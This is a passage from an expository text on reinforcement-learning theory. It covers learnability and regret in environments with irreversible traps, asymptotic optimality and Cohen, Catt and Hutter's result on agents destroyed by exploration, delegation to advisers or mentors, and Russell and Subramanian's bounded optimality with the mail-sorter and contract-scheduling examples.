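Kosoy proves that if a countable class of environments is learnable, an agent will learn it by maximizing expected reward under any *prior* (an assignment of probabilities to the environments) that gives every member a positive probability. Such an agent minimizes its average regret under the prior. Because the class is learnable, some policies make this average approach zero, so the agent's average must too. Its regret in any one environment is at most the average divided by that environment's prior probability.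 For example, if the average is 0.00001 and an environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, regret there is at most 0.01.

### Two gates

Suppose an agent must go through one of two gates at its first step and can never come back. Behind one gate it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives 0. The left gate is the good one in environment $e_1$ and the right gate is the good one in $e_2$, but the agent can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two environments. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* traces the example to a book by Marcus Hutter, who called the first environment HeavenHell.

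| Policy | Regret in $e_1$ | Regret in $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 |
| Go left with probability $p$ | $1 - p$ | $p$ |

The two regrets always add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more, however far ahead the agent looks. Each environment has a perfect policy and is learnable on its own, but the class containing both is not learnable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "irreducible regret" for the average regret that remains when no single policy is optimal in environments the agent cannot tell apart. If the two gates are equally likely to be the good one, the irreducible regret is one half.

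The arithmetic is the same as for the treasure and the monster, but regret also measures how much a way back would help. Suppose the agent could return from the bad gate after 1,000 steps and then take the other one. Its regret for a wrong first choice would be $1 - \gamma^{1000}$, which goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the class would be learnable. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the regret is more than 0.9999, almost as high as if it could never return. Learnability describes agents that look arbitrarily far ahead, so even in a learnable class, a reversible mistake may be as ruinous as a trap for an agent with a short horizon.

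Whether a class is learnable also depends on what information the best policy can use. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a fair coin flip after the agent's choice decides which gate is the good one. The agent's prospects are the same as under an even prior over $e_1$ and $e_2$. But now even the best policy earns only one half on average, so every policy has zero regret and the class is learnable. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy's overview of the wider research programme, describes the same effect for any prior. Merging all the environments into a single random one leaves the agent that maximizes expected reward with zero regret. An agent can therefore have zero regret without doing well, because no policy could have done better.

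### When the agent can always go back

Traps are the only obstacle in the two-gate example, which suggests that an agent can learn if there are none. Theorists have proved this for finite Markov decision processes and calculated how long learning takes. In such an environment, the agent sees which of finitely many states it is in, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The *diameter* $D$ measures how hard it is to get around. For each ordered pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and $D$ is the largest of these averages. There are no traps if $D$ is finite, but in the two-gate example it is infinite.

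Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved the standard bound in 2010 for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability, and follows the policy that would be best if the truth were the most favourable case within those ranges. If the environment is that good, the agent does well. If not, it soon gets evidence that narrows the ranges. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret after $T$ steps is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

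$$34\, D\, S\, \sqrt{A\, T \log(T/\delta)}$$

Here is what the bound gives for a small environment with 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 5, when $\delta$ is 5%.

| Steps | Bound on total regret | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | $1.1 \times 10^8$ | 1.1 |
| $10^{10}$ | $1.2 \times 10^9$ | 0.12 |
| $10^{12}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.013 |

After 100 million steps the bound still rules nothing out, since no agent can lose more than 1 per step. The constants are loose, and the algorithm can learn much faster than the bound guarantees. But some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable, because Jaksch, Ortner and Auer also showed that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

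The number of states can matter more than the diameter. Kosoy's overview describes a game in which the agent types a password, one binary digit at a time, and starts again if the completed password is wrong. With 20 digits, the agent can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps, so it can recover quickly from any mistake. The rules and the password together also have a very short description. But the agent can find the password only by brute force, which takes about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps. The bound for UCRL2 is large enough to allow for this because every partly typed password is a separate state, and there are about a million of them. Kosoy uses the game to show that one cannot replace $S$ in such a bound with something as small as the length of the environment's description.

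### All computable environments

The most ambitious class contains every environment that some program can simulate. It includes both versions of the two gates, so it is not learnable. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied a weaker standard, which compares the agent with the best policy available *from its present position*. Let $V_e^\pi(h_t)$ be the value that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $e$ after the history $h_t$, and $V_e^*(h_t)$ the highest value that any policy could have from there. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

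$$V_e^*(h_t) - V_e^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to 0, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

An agent that has gone through the bad gate meets this standard, since no policy could now do better. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as apparently unavoidable when learning in environments with traps. An asymptotically optimal agent has therefore learned to make the best of its situation, even if that situation is terrible.

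Even so, the standard is often out of reach. Lattimore and Hutter consider policies that never randomize, and the class of all computable environments that involve no chance. They prove that

- for any computable discounting of future rewards, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal;
- no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal;
- for some ways of discounting, no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.

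The proof of the result about strong optimality starts with an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop choosing long runs of "down", because each run would lower its value. A second environment is the same up to that point, but after it, a long enough run of "down" makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never produces such a run, so it has the same history in both environments. It continues to get at most 1/2 in the second, where the best policy could get at least 3/4.

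Every computable policy fails in some computable environment. If a program computes the agent's next action, the environment can be another program that runs it and rewards only the opposite action. The agent then earns 0 forever, while a policy that always took the opposite action would earn 1 at every step.

For the last result, Lattimore and Hutter give the reward at step $k$ a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$. After $t$ steps, about half of the remaining weight falls on the next $t$ steps, so the agent looks further ahead over time. To find out whether a long stretch of "down" pays off, it would have to try "down" for a fixed fraction of the number of steps it has already taken. If it keeps doing this, its average shortfall never converges to zero, and if it stops, it may miss the reward. With a constant discount factor, the horizon stays fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter show that a weakly optimal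 policy exists, although no program can compute it.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent with a bounded horizon that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's result, because Inq explores at random. The probability that it is about to explore for a long stretch goes to 0, so its expected loss of value does too, but such stretches keep occurring. A policy without randomness would lose value for certain whenever it began such a stretch, so it could avoid the loss only by not exploring for that long.

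Asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve in smaller classes of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves it for agents that favour the most promising hypotheses they have not yet ruled out. The proof covers finite and compact classes of arbitrary environments, with or without traps, but an agent in a trap still counts as optimal.

### Why thorough explorers get destroyed

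*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that meeting this standard is bad for an agent. The main theorem concerns a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment where its prospects never approach receiving maximal reward forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. For any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps getting into some recognizable situation from which a fixed course of action, of limited length, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

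If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses every such opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost these opportunities "incapacitated" because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could lose them all only by losing most of its abilities.

The proof relies on a lemma that the agent tries everything. Suppose the agent keeps returning to a certain roof but will jump off only five times in its life. There is a computable environment that behaves like the true one until the sixth jump and then gives maximal reward forever. Everything the agent sees fits this environment too, so it would act the same way there and pass up the maximal reward each time it returned to the roof after the fifth jump. It would then not be asymptotically optimal in that environment, which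 contradicts the starting assumption. So the agent must keep jumping for as long as it can. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, about events that remain accessible in a positive fraction of all steps. They stress that asymptotic optimality dooms the agent even though it ignores all past mistakes and is therefore a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

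The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, so an agent that explores rarely may last a very long time. The theorem also depends on the size of the environment class, because an agent that could rule out from the start that jumping off roofs leads to heaven would have no reason to keep checking.

An agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior can stop exploring, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step and giving up if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come is 102/103, another try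 is worth at most 0.455, and the agent gives up for good. If the date was step 101, the agent gets 1/2 at every later step when it could have had 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, may stop exploring in the same way, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

### Assuming that there are no traps

Most theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists several versions of this assumption. One is that the agent can always get from any state to any other, as in the bound with the diameter. Another is that somebody returns the agent to the starting state from time to time. A third version defines regret relative to the states the agent has actually reached, so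 falling into a trap does not count against the agent, just as it does not under asymptotic optimality.

These assumptions suit a program that learns chess, because a lost game wastes only time. Kosoy objects to them for spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where no simulation captures every detail of the physical world, so the agent has to do some of its learning on the job. Algorithms that have good guarantees under these assumptions, over a general enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues compare assuming there are no traps with the familiar assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse with other noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail completely in a world that has them.

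### Judging a policy by its average

One can also allow traps and stop requiring a guarantee that holds in every environment. Suppose the agent at the two gates assigns probability 0.4 to $e_1$ and 0.6 to $e_2$. It goes right and gets an expected reward of 0.6, the most any policy can achieve under this prior, but its regret is 1 if the environment is $e_1$.

A best policy of this kind exists for every prior, with or without traps, but how well it does in the true environment depends on the prior. If the prior assigns a high enough probability to a harmless action being ruinous, the agent will never take that action and so never learn that it is harmless. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". Traps also make the best policy extremely hard to compute, even for a few hypotheses with a few states each.

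A prior that is too optimistic creates a different danger, because the agent may underestimate the risk of a trap. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a choice between two arms, one of which gives a high reward but is a trap in some worlds. When their prior was badly wrong, ordinary Bayesian agents treated the world as mostly safe and kept pulling the trapped arm, which frequently caused catastrophes. Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and acts on it, helped only slightly. An *infra-Bayesian* agent, which considers a set of probability distributions and maximizes its expected reward under the worst of them, did better in risky worlds. In a relatively safe setting, it had substantially higher regret than the others because it kept guarding against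 the risk.

The experiment has no lasting states, so an agent can change arms at any time. This kind of caution helps much less at the two gates. If an infra-Bayesian agent's set of probability distributions includes, for each gate, one that assigns probability 1 to that gate being the good one, the best the agent can do is toss a fair coin, which guarantees it an expected payoff of one half.

### Asking someone who knows

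An agent at the two gates could do much better if it had somebody to ask. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can let an adviser choose its action at any step, then observe the action and what happens. The adviser need only be *sane*, which means that it never takes an action that loses value in the long run, and that in every state it has a probability of more than some fixed $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. At the gates, a sane adviser always takes the good one, so an agent that delegates its first step has no regret in either environment.

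Delegating every step would not work in general. If every action is safe but some give more reward, an adviser who acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that always defers to this adviser never improves. The agent therefore has to work out when it can safely act alone.

Kosoy's algorithm starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which specifies an environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis that is still credible gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because a sane adviser never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser, whose choice is evidence about which hypotheses are wrong. The algorithm discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes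 very small.

Kosoy proves that the regret of this algorithm is at most

$$C \left(N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + A\right)(\bar{t} + 1)\right)^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly an ordinary, recoverable error can be. The bound applies once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The class is therefore learnable with an adviser even if it contains traps, but the rate is slow. To make regret ten times smaller, the agent has to look 10,000 times further ahead. The number of delegations grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so it becomes ten times larger over the same range.

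The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that can face any computable environment. Its probability of deferring to a mentor depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so. In the limit, that probability goes to 0 and Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor rather than with the best possible performance, so if the mentor always misses a great opportunity, Mentee may miss it too. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

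Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Their agent assumes that what is right in one state is probably right in similar states, and asks its mentor for help when the present state is unlike any it knows. They measure regret by comparing the agent's reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting state, so regret includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. Both regret and the number of requests for help grow sublinearly with time, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

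The drawback is that the agent learns more slowly as the number $n$ of dimensions in which states can differ increases. Regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. To make its average regret ten times smaller, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension and $10^{22}$ times as many with ten.

Some restriction on the mentor is necessary too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances. Because the chances multiply, an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Without a restriction on the mentor, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can become both safe and self-sufficient if the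 mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where no mistake is fatal.

All these results assume that somebody already knows where the traps are, or at least acts as if they did. Kosoy accepts in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is unrealistic and that prior knowledge limits what anyone can guarantee. If the adviser has only beliefs about the environment, Kosoy shows that, under suitable conditions, the agent will do about as well as possible, judged by those beliefs. For example, an adviser who is 60% sure that a gate is the right one can get the agent through it, but neither of them can be sure that it is the right one.

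Sanity is an even stronger requirement when a disaster is already approaching. Suppose every step carries some chance of a catastrophe that only the right countermeasures would prevent. Any delay then loses value in the long run, so a sane adviser must already be taking the best possible countermeasures. As Kosoy points out in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, the original guarantee therefore doesn't help people who want an agent to prevent a catastrophe they cannot prevent themselves.

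## What can a given machine do in time?

Learning theorists compare an agent with the best policy for its environment, and usually ignore how long either takes to compute. On a real machine, computing time can decide the outcome. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed that a behaviour is feasible for a given machine if some program makes the machine produce each action at the right moment.

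### Programs and the behaviour they produce

An *agent function* $f$ is a policy without randomness. It assigns an action to every finite sequence of observations. Time passes in steps, and $f$ specifies what the agent does at each step. Doing nothing counts as an action.

An *architecture* $M$ (a single machine, unlike the environment class $\mathcal{M}$) runs the agent's program. It has a finite language $\mathcal{L}_M$, which contains every program it can run. At each step it takes the program $l$, the internal state $i$ and the latest observation $o$, and returns a new internal state and an action:

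$$M(l, i, o) = (i', a)$$

The machine can execute only a limited number of instructions per step. If the program hasn't reached a decision by the end of a step, the agent does nothing or repeats its last action. Running $l$ on $M$ therefore produces an action for every sequence of observations, and this defines an agent function, $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$. The feasible functions are those that some program produces:

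$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M:\; f = \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \,\}$$

Suppose solving a mathematical clue reveals which of two doors is safe, and both doors lock after ten steps. A program that needs 12 steps to solve the clue implements the function "stand still for 12 steps, then walk to the safe door", which fails because the door has already locked. On a machine twice as fast, the same program computes the same answer but implements "stand still for six steps, then walk to the safe door", which succeeds. A function is computable if some program *eventually* returns its value, whereas feasibility requires the value in time. Infinitely many functions are computable, but $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$ is finite because $\mathcal{L}_M$ is.

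Like any policy, an agent function can depend only on the observations, so the definition also respects the limits of the agent's knowledge. But $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$ involves no goal. "Dial 000000" belongs to it, whether or not it opens the safe. To say that a *task* is feasible, one can add the machine to the definition of uniform success:

$$\exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M\;\; \forall e \in \mathcal{M}:\; \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \text{ succeeds in } e$$

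A task can fail this test because the agent lacks information or because it lacks time.

Russell and Subramanian use chess under tournament rules as their main example. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move in any position. But the environment includes a clock, and the program would run out of time before finishing its search. The ideal function, which scores as many points as possible against human grandmasters, would have to produce the right moves in time. They claim that no program for a standard personal computer can do this. The slowness of exhaustive search makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, since a proof would have to rule out every other program too.

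### Four standards of rationality

Four standards of rational behaviour differ in what they maximize over.

| Standard | What it selects | Alternatives it considers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | An agent function | All agent functions, whether or not a machine can run them |
| Calculative rationality | The action that was best when deliberation began | All actions, with no charge for the time spent choosing |
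| Metalevel rationality | A computation and the action it leads to, for each decision | All such pairs, with no charge for choosing among them |
| Bounded optimality | A program | All programs that $M$ can run |

To compare agent functions, a designer assigns a probability $p(e)$ to each environment and a utility $U(f, e)$ to the history that $f$ produces there. The value of $f$ is the average:

$$V(f) = \sum_{e} p(e)\, U(f, e)$$

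A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value of all. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) calculated the work needed to find this function for a small agent with two actions and two possible observations, acting once a second for one minute. Working backwards through all the decisions the agent might face takes about $4.43 \times 10^{35}$ operations. At a billion operations a second, this would take about a billion times the age of the universe.

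Perfect rationality still serves as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges a significant gap between the theory and current practice. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy maximizes reward without accounting for the agent's own computation.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game is calculatively rational. It will find the right move, though it may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II", takes this time into account. For each move, a metalevel-rational player examines the lines of play that lead to the best choice within the time limit. But working out which lines those are also takes time, and may be harder than choosing the move. If the agent tries to save time on that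 too, it must solve a third problem, how long to spend on the second, and so on.

Bounded optimality avoids this regress by moving the maximization from the agent to its designer:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(\mathrm{Agent}(l, M))$$

The program may reason about what to think about, or follow simple rules of thumb. It is judged only by how well it does on average with the machine's actual speed and memory. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) argues that it makes no sense to speak of a rational action for a bounded system, because that means asking what the system should do when it cannot calculate what it should do. One can ask only which configuration of the system would do best on average over the decisions it will face.

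Restricting the set of policies can change which kind of policy is best. In an example from game theory, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. In the usual version, he scores 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. He must treat both exits alike, so always leaving scores 0 and never leaving scores 1. If he leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, he scores 4/3 on average, which is the most he can get. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses an example based on this one to show that a randomizing agent can be uniquely optimal within a restricted class, although it is never uniquely optimal among all agents.

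The same work shows that Bellman's principle, by which an optimal policy is also optimal from every later point on, can fail within a restricted class of policies. In the driver's case, the best policy from the second exit onwards is always to leave, but the best policy for the whole journey has him leave there only one time in three.

Limits on memory also matter when agents play against each other. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unbounded players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, defection is their only equilibrium strategy. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

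### Sorting letters against the clock

Nobody knows the bounded-optimal chess program for a personal computer, but Russell and Subramanian could find the optimum for much simpler machines. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter. It must send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. It scores 1 for the right bin and 0 for a wrong one.

The machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which here is the chance of choosing the right bin. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When the machine has to act, it uses the result of the best procedure that has finished. In Russell and Subramanian's numerical example, procedure $r_1$ takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, $r_2$ takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and $r_3$ takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The table gives the value of several programs under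 three kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 per second | Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | **0.50** | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| $r_3$ | 0 | **0.35** | 0.21 |
| $r_1 r_2$ | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.25** |
| $r_1 r_2 r_3$ | 0.20 | 0 | **0.25** |

If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Running another procedure first would only delay it, as $r_1$ delays $r_2$ beyond the sixth second.

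When each second has a fixed cost, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. In this example, each procedure gains exactly 0.1 of quality per second, so the longest procedure is best if a second costs less than 0.1. If it costs more, it is better not to read the letter at all.

In the last column, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the ten seconds, and a signal tells the machine when it arrives. The value of $r_1 r_2 r_3$ is

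$$(0.7 - 0.2) \times 0.2 + (1 - 0.7) \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

because $r_1$ finishes after 2 seconds, $r_2$ after 7 and $r_3$ too late to matter. Starting with $r_1$ gives the machine something to use if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, which is worth 0.06 on average. It also delays $r_2$ by two seconds, which costs 0.06. The tie results from the proportion between quality and time. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.3, the sequence $r_1 r_2$ would score 0.30, while the best single procedure would still score 0.25.

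With an uncertain deadline, the designer thus has to compare sequences. At least one optimal sequence always has its procedures in order of increasing quality, but 40 procedures still leave about a trillion such sequences. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that builds the best one from the best shorter sequences. Its number of steps grows with $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ their total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, and so on up to 40 seconds, this product is about 1.3 million.

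They tested the algorithm on a simulated sorter with 40 such procedures, each a neural network. A network that ran for $t$ seconds had an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% for one second and 99% for five. Letters arrived at random intervals. The best sequence and the best single network both did the most useful work per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, because it already had a quick first guess when the next letter came early.

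These results show that provably bounded-optimal programs exist for machines simple enough to analyse, but they rely on the signal that announces the deadline. Without that signal, an agent that keeps thinking risks missing the deadline, a case Russell and Subramanian did not treat.

### Programs for unknown deadlines

An exact optimum can change with a small change in the machine. With a deadline at 6 seconds, the best program is $r_2$, but on a machine 20% faster, $r_3$ finishes in 5.8 seconds and becomes the best. *Asymptotic bounded optimality* is a looser standard that ignores such differences. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ gets on $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be a machine $k$ times as fast. The program $l$ meets the standard if

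$$\exists k, n_0\;\; \forall l'\;\; \forall n > n_0:\; V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

In other words, speeding up the machine by a fixed factor $k$ is enough for $l$ to match every rival in all environments of complexity above $n_0$. The same $k$ must work for all these rivals and environments. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they call two sorting algorithms equally efficient although one takes twice as long. Russell and Subramanian prove that this ordinary kind of optimality is a special case of the kind they define.

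They then construct programs that meet the standard whatever the deadline. Such a *universal* program runs a series of programs, each designed for a known deadline twice as long as the previous one's. For the three sorting procedures and deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the universal program does nothing, then runs $r_1$, $r_1$ again, and $r_3$. The next table compares this series with the sequence $r_1 r_2$ when the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first ten seconds.

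| Program | Machine | First result | Better result | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1 r_2$ | $M$ | 0.2 after 2 s | 0.5 after 7 s | 0.25 |
| Universal | $M$ | 0.2 after 2 s | 0.7 after 11 s | 0.16 |
| Universal | $4M$ | 0.2 after 0.5 s | 0.7 after 2.75 s | 0.55 |

On the original machine, the universal program wastes time by running $r_1$ twice. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program always does at least as well as $r_1 r_2$ does on the original machine, and it does better from 2.75 seconds onwards. The best program designed for the faster machine and this range of deadlines would score 0.58, which is only slightly more.

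A factor of four is enough in general if each program in the series is optimal for its own deadline. If these programs themselves need a speed-up of $k$, the universal program needs $4k$. The factor comes from work on *contract algorithms*, which must know their running time in advance and may return nothing if interrupted. To make one interruptible, a scheduler can run it for 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on. Just before the 8-second run ends, 15 seconds have passed and the longest completed run is 4 seconds, a ratio of 3.75. For later runs the ratio approaches 4. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, report that no schedule on a single processor achieves a lower worst-case ratio, a result that Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 1999. They themselves proved that the lowest ratio for $m$ processors is

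$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

This is 4 for one processor, 2.598 for two and about 1.4 for ten. The first two numbers are also the critical exponents for a controller that is given the exponent of its system and for one that is not, respectively. The proofs lead to the same equations. A schedule has to keep finishing longer runs before the elapsed time outgrows them, much as a controller has to learn before its errors outgrow what it has learned.

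A prediction of the deadline can help. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that every schedule with run lengths $\lambda 2^i$, for $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, has the optimal ratio of 4, so the scheduler can choose $\lambda$ to make a run end just before the predicted deadline. That run takes up about half of the elapsed time, so the ratio is about 2 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the ratio is still at most 4. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) extends the problem to several predictions or a probability distribution over deadlines, and *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends it to predictions that improve while the program runs.

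A universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops then. If each second of running time instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the right time to stop depends on that amount, so the designer has to supply an *aspiration level*, the quality of result at which the program stops. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of stopping rule *satisficing* and made it central to his theory of bounded rationality.

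### Which machine?

Feasibility in this sense has no meaning until someone specifies a machine. This suits an engineer who has a particular chip, but it gives no general answer to whether an agent could do something. Asymptotic bounded optimality removes the dependence on differences in speed of a constant factor. Russell and Subramanian also speculate that good designs stay much the same across machines that are neither very weak nor powerful enough to compute the ideal decision. Complexity theorists abstract further from the machine by asking whether running time grows polynomially with problem size.

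The machine may also change. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of the limits on thinking, so the agent has to decide how much effort to put into changing them. For example, a person who practises mental arithmetic may calculate faster later. $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$ can include such improvements only if they are part of the description of $M$ and its program from the start.

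*From Grind to Grasp* measures how much help a machine needs with a task, given what it has already worked out. The measure is the length of the shortest extra input that lets the machine, in its current state, reach the required performance within a given budget of work. A machine with too little time to search for a safe's six-digit combination might need the digits as input. If it had already found and stored them, it would need a much shorter input.

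*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent without mentioning a machine. It uses two numbers, a maximum depth for the goals and a failure rate, which limits how far the agent's chance of achieving those goals may fall below an optimal agent's. These numbers describe how well an agent performs, but not why. A good program on a slow machine and a bad program on a fast one could have the same two numbers, though only the second agent could do better without new hardware.

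### Which program?

A bounded-optimal program always exists, because $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite, but the definition gives no way to find it. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs. That number has about 20 million digits, so trying every program is impossible in practice.

Russell and Subramanian offer their algorithms for simple machines as a partial answer, along with a theorem about learning. Suppose a learner finds procedures within $\epsilon$ of the best available quality for each running time, and estimates their qualities to within $\epsilon_q$. A program built from these procedures and estimates falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The theorem applies only to kinds of procedures that can be learned this well, and it leaves out the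 learner's computing time because the learner is outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer classes of programs.

The designer therefore supplies the resources needed to find the program. Ortega distinguishes the resources an agent uses while running from those its designer uses to build it. If an agent has to design its own program, both must come from the same limited supply, and the regress that bounded optimality avoided returns.

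The philosopher Thorstad connects this regress with a second paradox, that good deliberation by a bounded agent sometimes seems to lead to an irrational act. One response is to judge the act by the deliberation that produced it. Russell's view is close to this, since he judges the whole program and has no separate standard for a single act. Thorstad instead defends "level separation". On such a view, a chess player can be right to stop thinking after two minutes and still make a bad move.

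*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests satisficing, or settling for what is good enough, as a guide to correct behaviour for software agents, which have to decide when to stop, when to delegate and when to ask a human supervisor. Russell and Subramanian objected that Simon's work on satisficing optimized the aspiration level for certain problems but kept the agent's design fixed. However, a satisfactory program is enough to establish that a task is feasible, whether or not it is the best program.

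Psychologists also use bounded optimality to explain behaviour they already observe. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, apply it to theories of how people act, and Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, uses it to ask which of all possible minds are feasible for a human brain. Russell remarks that with enough assumptions, one can show that people's apparent mistakes come from a program well designed for human hardware. This weakens such explanations unless there is independent evidence for the assumed limits, because a theorist could otherwise choose limits to fit almost any mistake.

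### Which environments?

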